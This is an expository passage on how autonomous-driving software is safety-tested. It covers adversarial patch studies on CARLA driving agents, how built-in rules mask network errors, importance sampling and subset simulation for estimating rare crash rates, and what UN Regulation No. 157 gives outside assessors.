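When a tester attacks only the neural network, the rest of the car's software cannot correct the network's mistakes. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for three systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition. They used the weights of each system's network to design a patch, placed it in the simulated scene, and had the complete system drive past. These attacks change what the camera sees rather than how traffic moves, but the same question about safeguards applies to both.

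Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. Patches designed to steer it off course failed every time at first, even though they misled the networks. On a straight road, the network in a system called TCP planned a left turn, but the car didn't turn left because TCP steers towards the next GPS target on the route if the planned points lie too far from it. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the car left its lane.

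A second system, NEAT, has a similar rule, but the attack still failed with that rule switched off. Wong and colleagues think it failed because of the controller that converts planned points into steering. They also calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

Attacking the network alone would have overstated the danger from steering patches. Querying the complete system, which includes the car's rules and controllers, shows what the car does. But if the car stays in its lane, the queries don't show whether the patch failed to change the network's output or a rule overrode the change. The difference matters if a later software version changes the rule, or if the car drives somewhere without a reliable GPS signal. To tell the two apart, Wong and colleagues had to inspect the network's output and disable parts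 of the code.

Similarly, a tester who can only query the planner can see that the ego vehicle hit the cut-in car, but not whether the planner failed to detect the car, expected it to stay in its lane, or chose a bad plan. Seyam and colleagues could separate detection failures from planning failures only because they had access to the planner's detections.

Choosing queries carefully can narrow down the cause of a failure. Warner and colleagues grouped the position errors that had made the truck crash and looked for common patterns. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors, and the largest effects came just before the collision. They could then reproduce the failures by replaying the typical patterns. From this, a developer can learn which errors the system cannot tolerate and when, but not which lines of code to change.

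### How likely is the failure?

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation estimates how often failures occur. KING and AdvSim do only falsification, so their attack success rates don't measure how often other drivers behave in the way that causes the crash.

To estimate a probability, the tester needs a model $p(x)$ of how often each traffic situation $x$ occurs. The simplest method draws situations from $p$ and counts crashes, but it takes a huge number of runs when crashes are rare. Importance sampling draws from a more dangerous distribution $q$ and gives each crash a weight to correct for this:

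$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]$$

Suppose 1 in 10,000 real cut-ins leaves a gap of less than 5 metres. The tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins this tight, and the planner crashes in 20% of those and in none of the others. The raw crash rate in simulation is 10%. Each crash gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.0002 = 0.00002$, or one crash in 50,000 real cut-ins.

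For this to work, $q$ must include every kind of situation in which the planner can crash. If the planner crashes when a car reverses towards it, but $q$ contains no reversing cars, the estimate is too low. A tester also can't weight KING's or STRIVE's crashes this way, because their optimisers don't draw scenes from a known $q$.

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one run in ten comes close to a crash, and one in ten of those comes closer still, six such steps lead to a one-in-a-million event. The tester estimates the probability of each step separately, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for the final event. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

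*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) estimated failure rates at a simulated four-way junction by direct counting. The ego vehicle observed one other car through a noisy sensor. When the other car came from the south, the same direction as the ego vehicle, there were 1,028 crashes in 707.2 million runs, or 1.45 per million. When it came from the north, there were 1,892 in 2.5 million, about 520 times the rate. Simulating all four directions took three weeks on a computer cluster.

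With the car coming from the south, a test of 2,000 random runs would find no crash 99.7% of the time. The count of 1,028 gives a statistical error of about 3%, but that applies only to the simulation, not to real roads. Both cars follow a simple driving model, and the researchers chose the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

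### What outside assessors can get

UN Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to give the approval authority a documentation package. Manufacturers can retain confidential analysis data but must open it for inspection, for example at their premises. Assessors also carry out or witness tests on a track and on public roads.

These provisions let an assessor check the manufacturer's reasoning and watch the whole system drive. They don't by themselves give the assessor a copy of the planner to run thousands of times in simulation, which even a black-box search needs, or access to its gradients or weights. Warner and colleagues ran a commercial planner without modifying it, by exchanging messages between it and their search program, but three of the paper's nine authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. An outside assessor would need similar cooperation.
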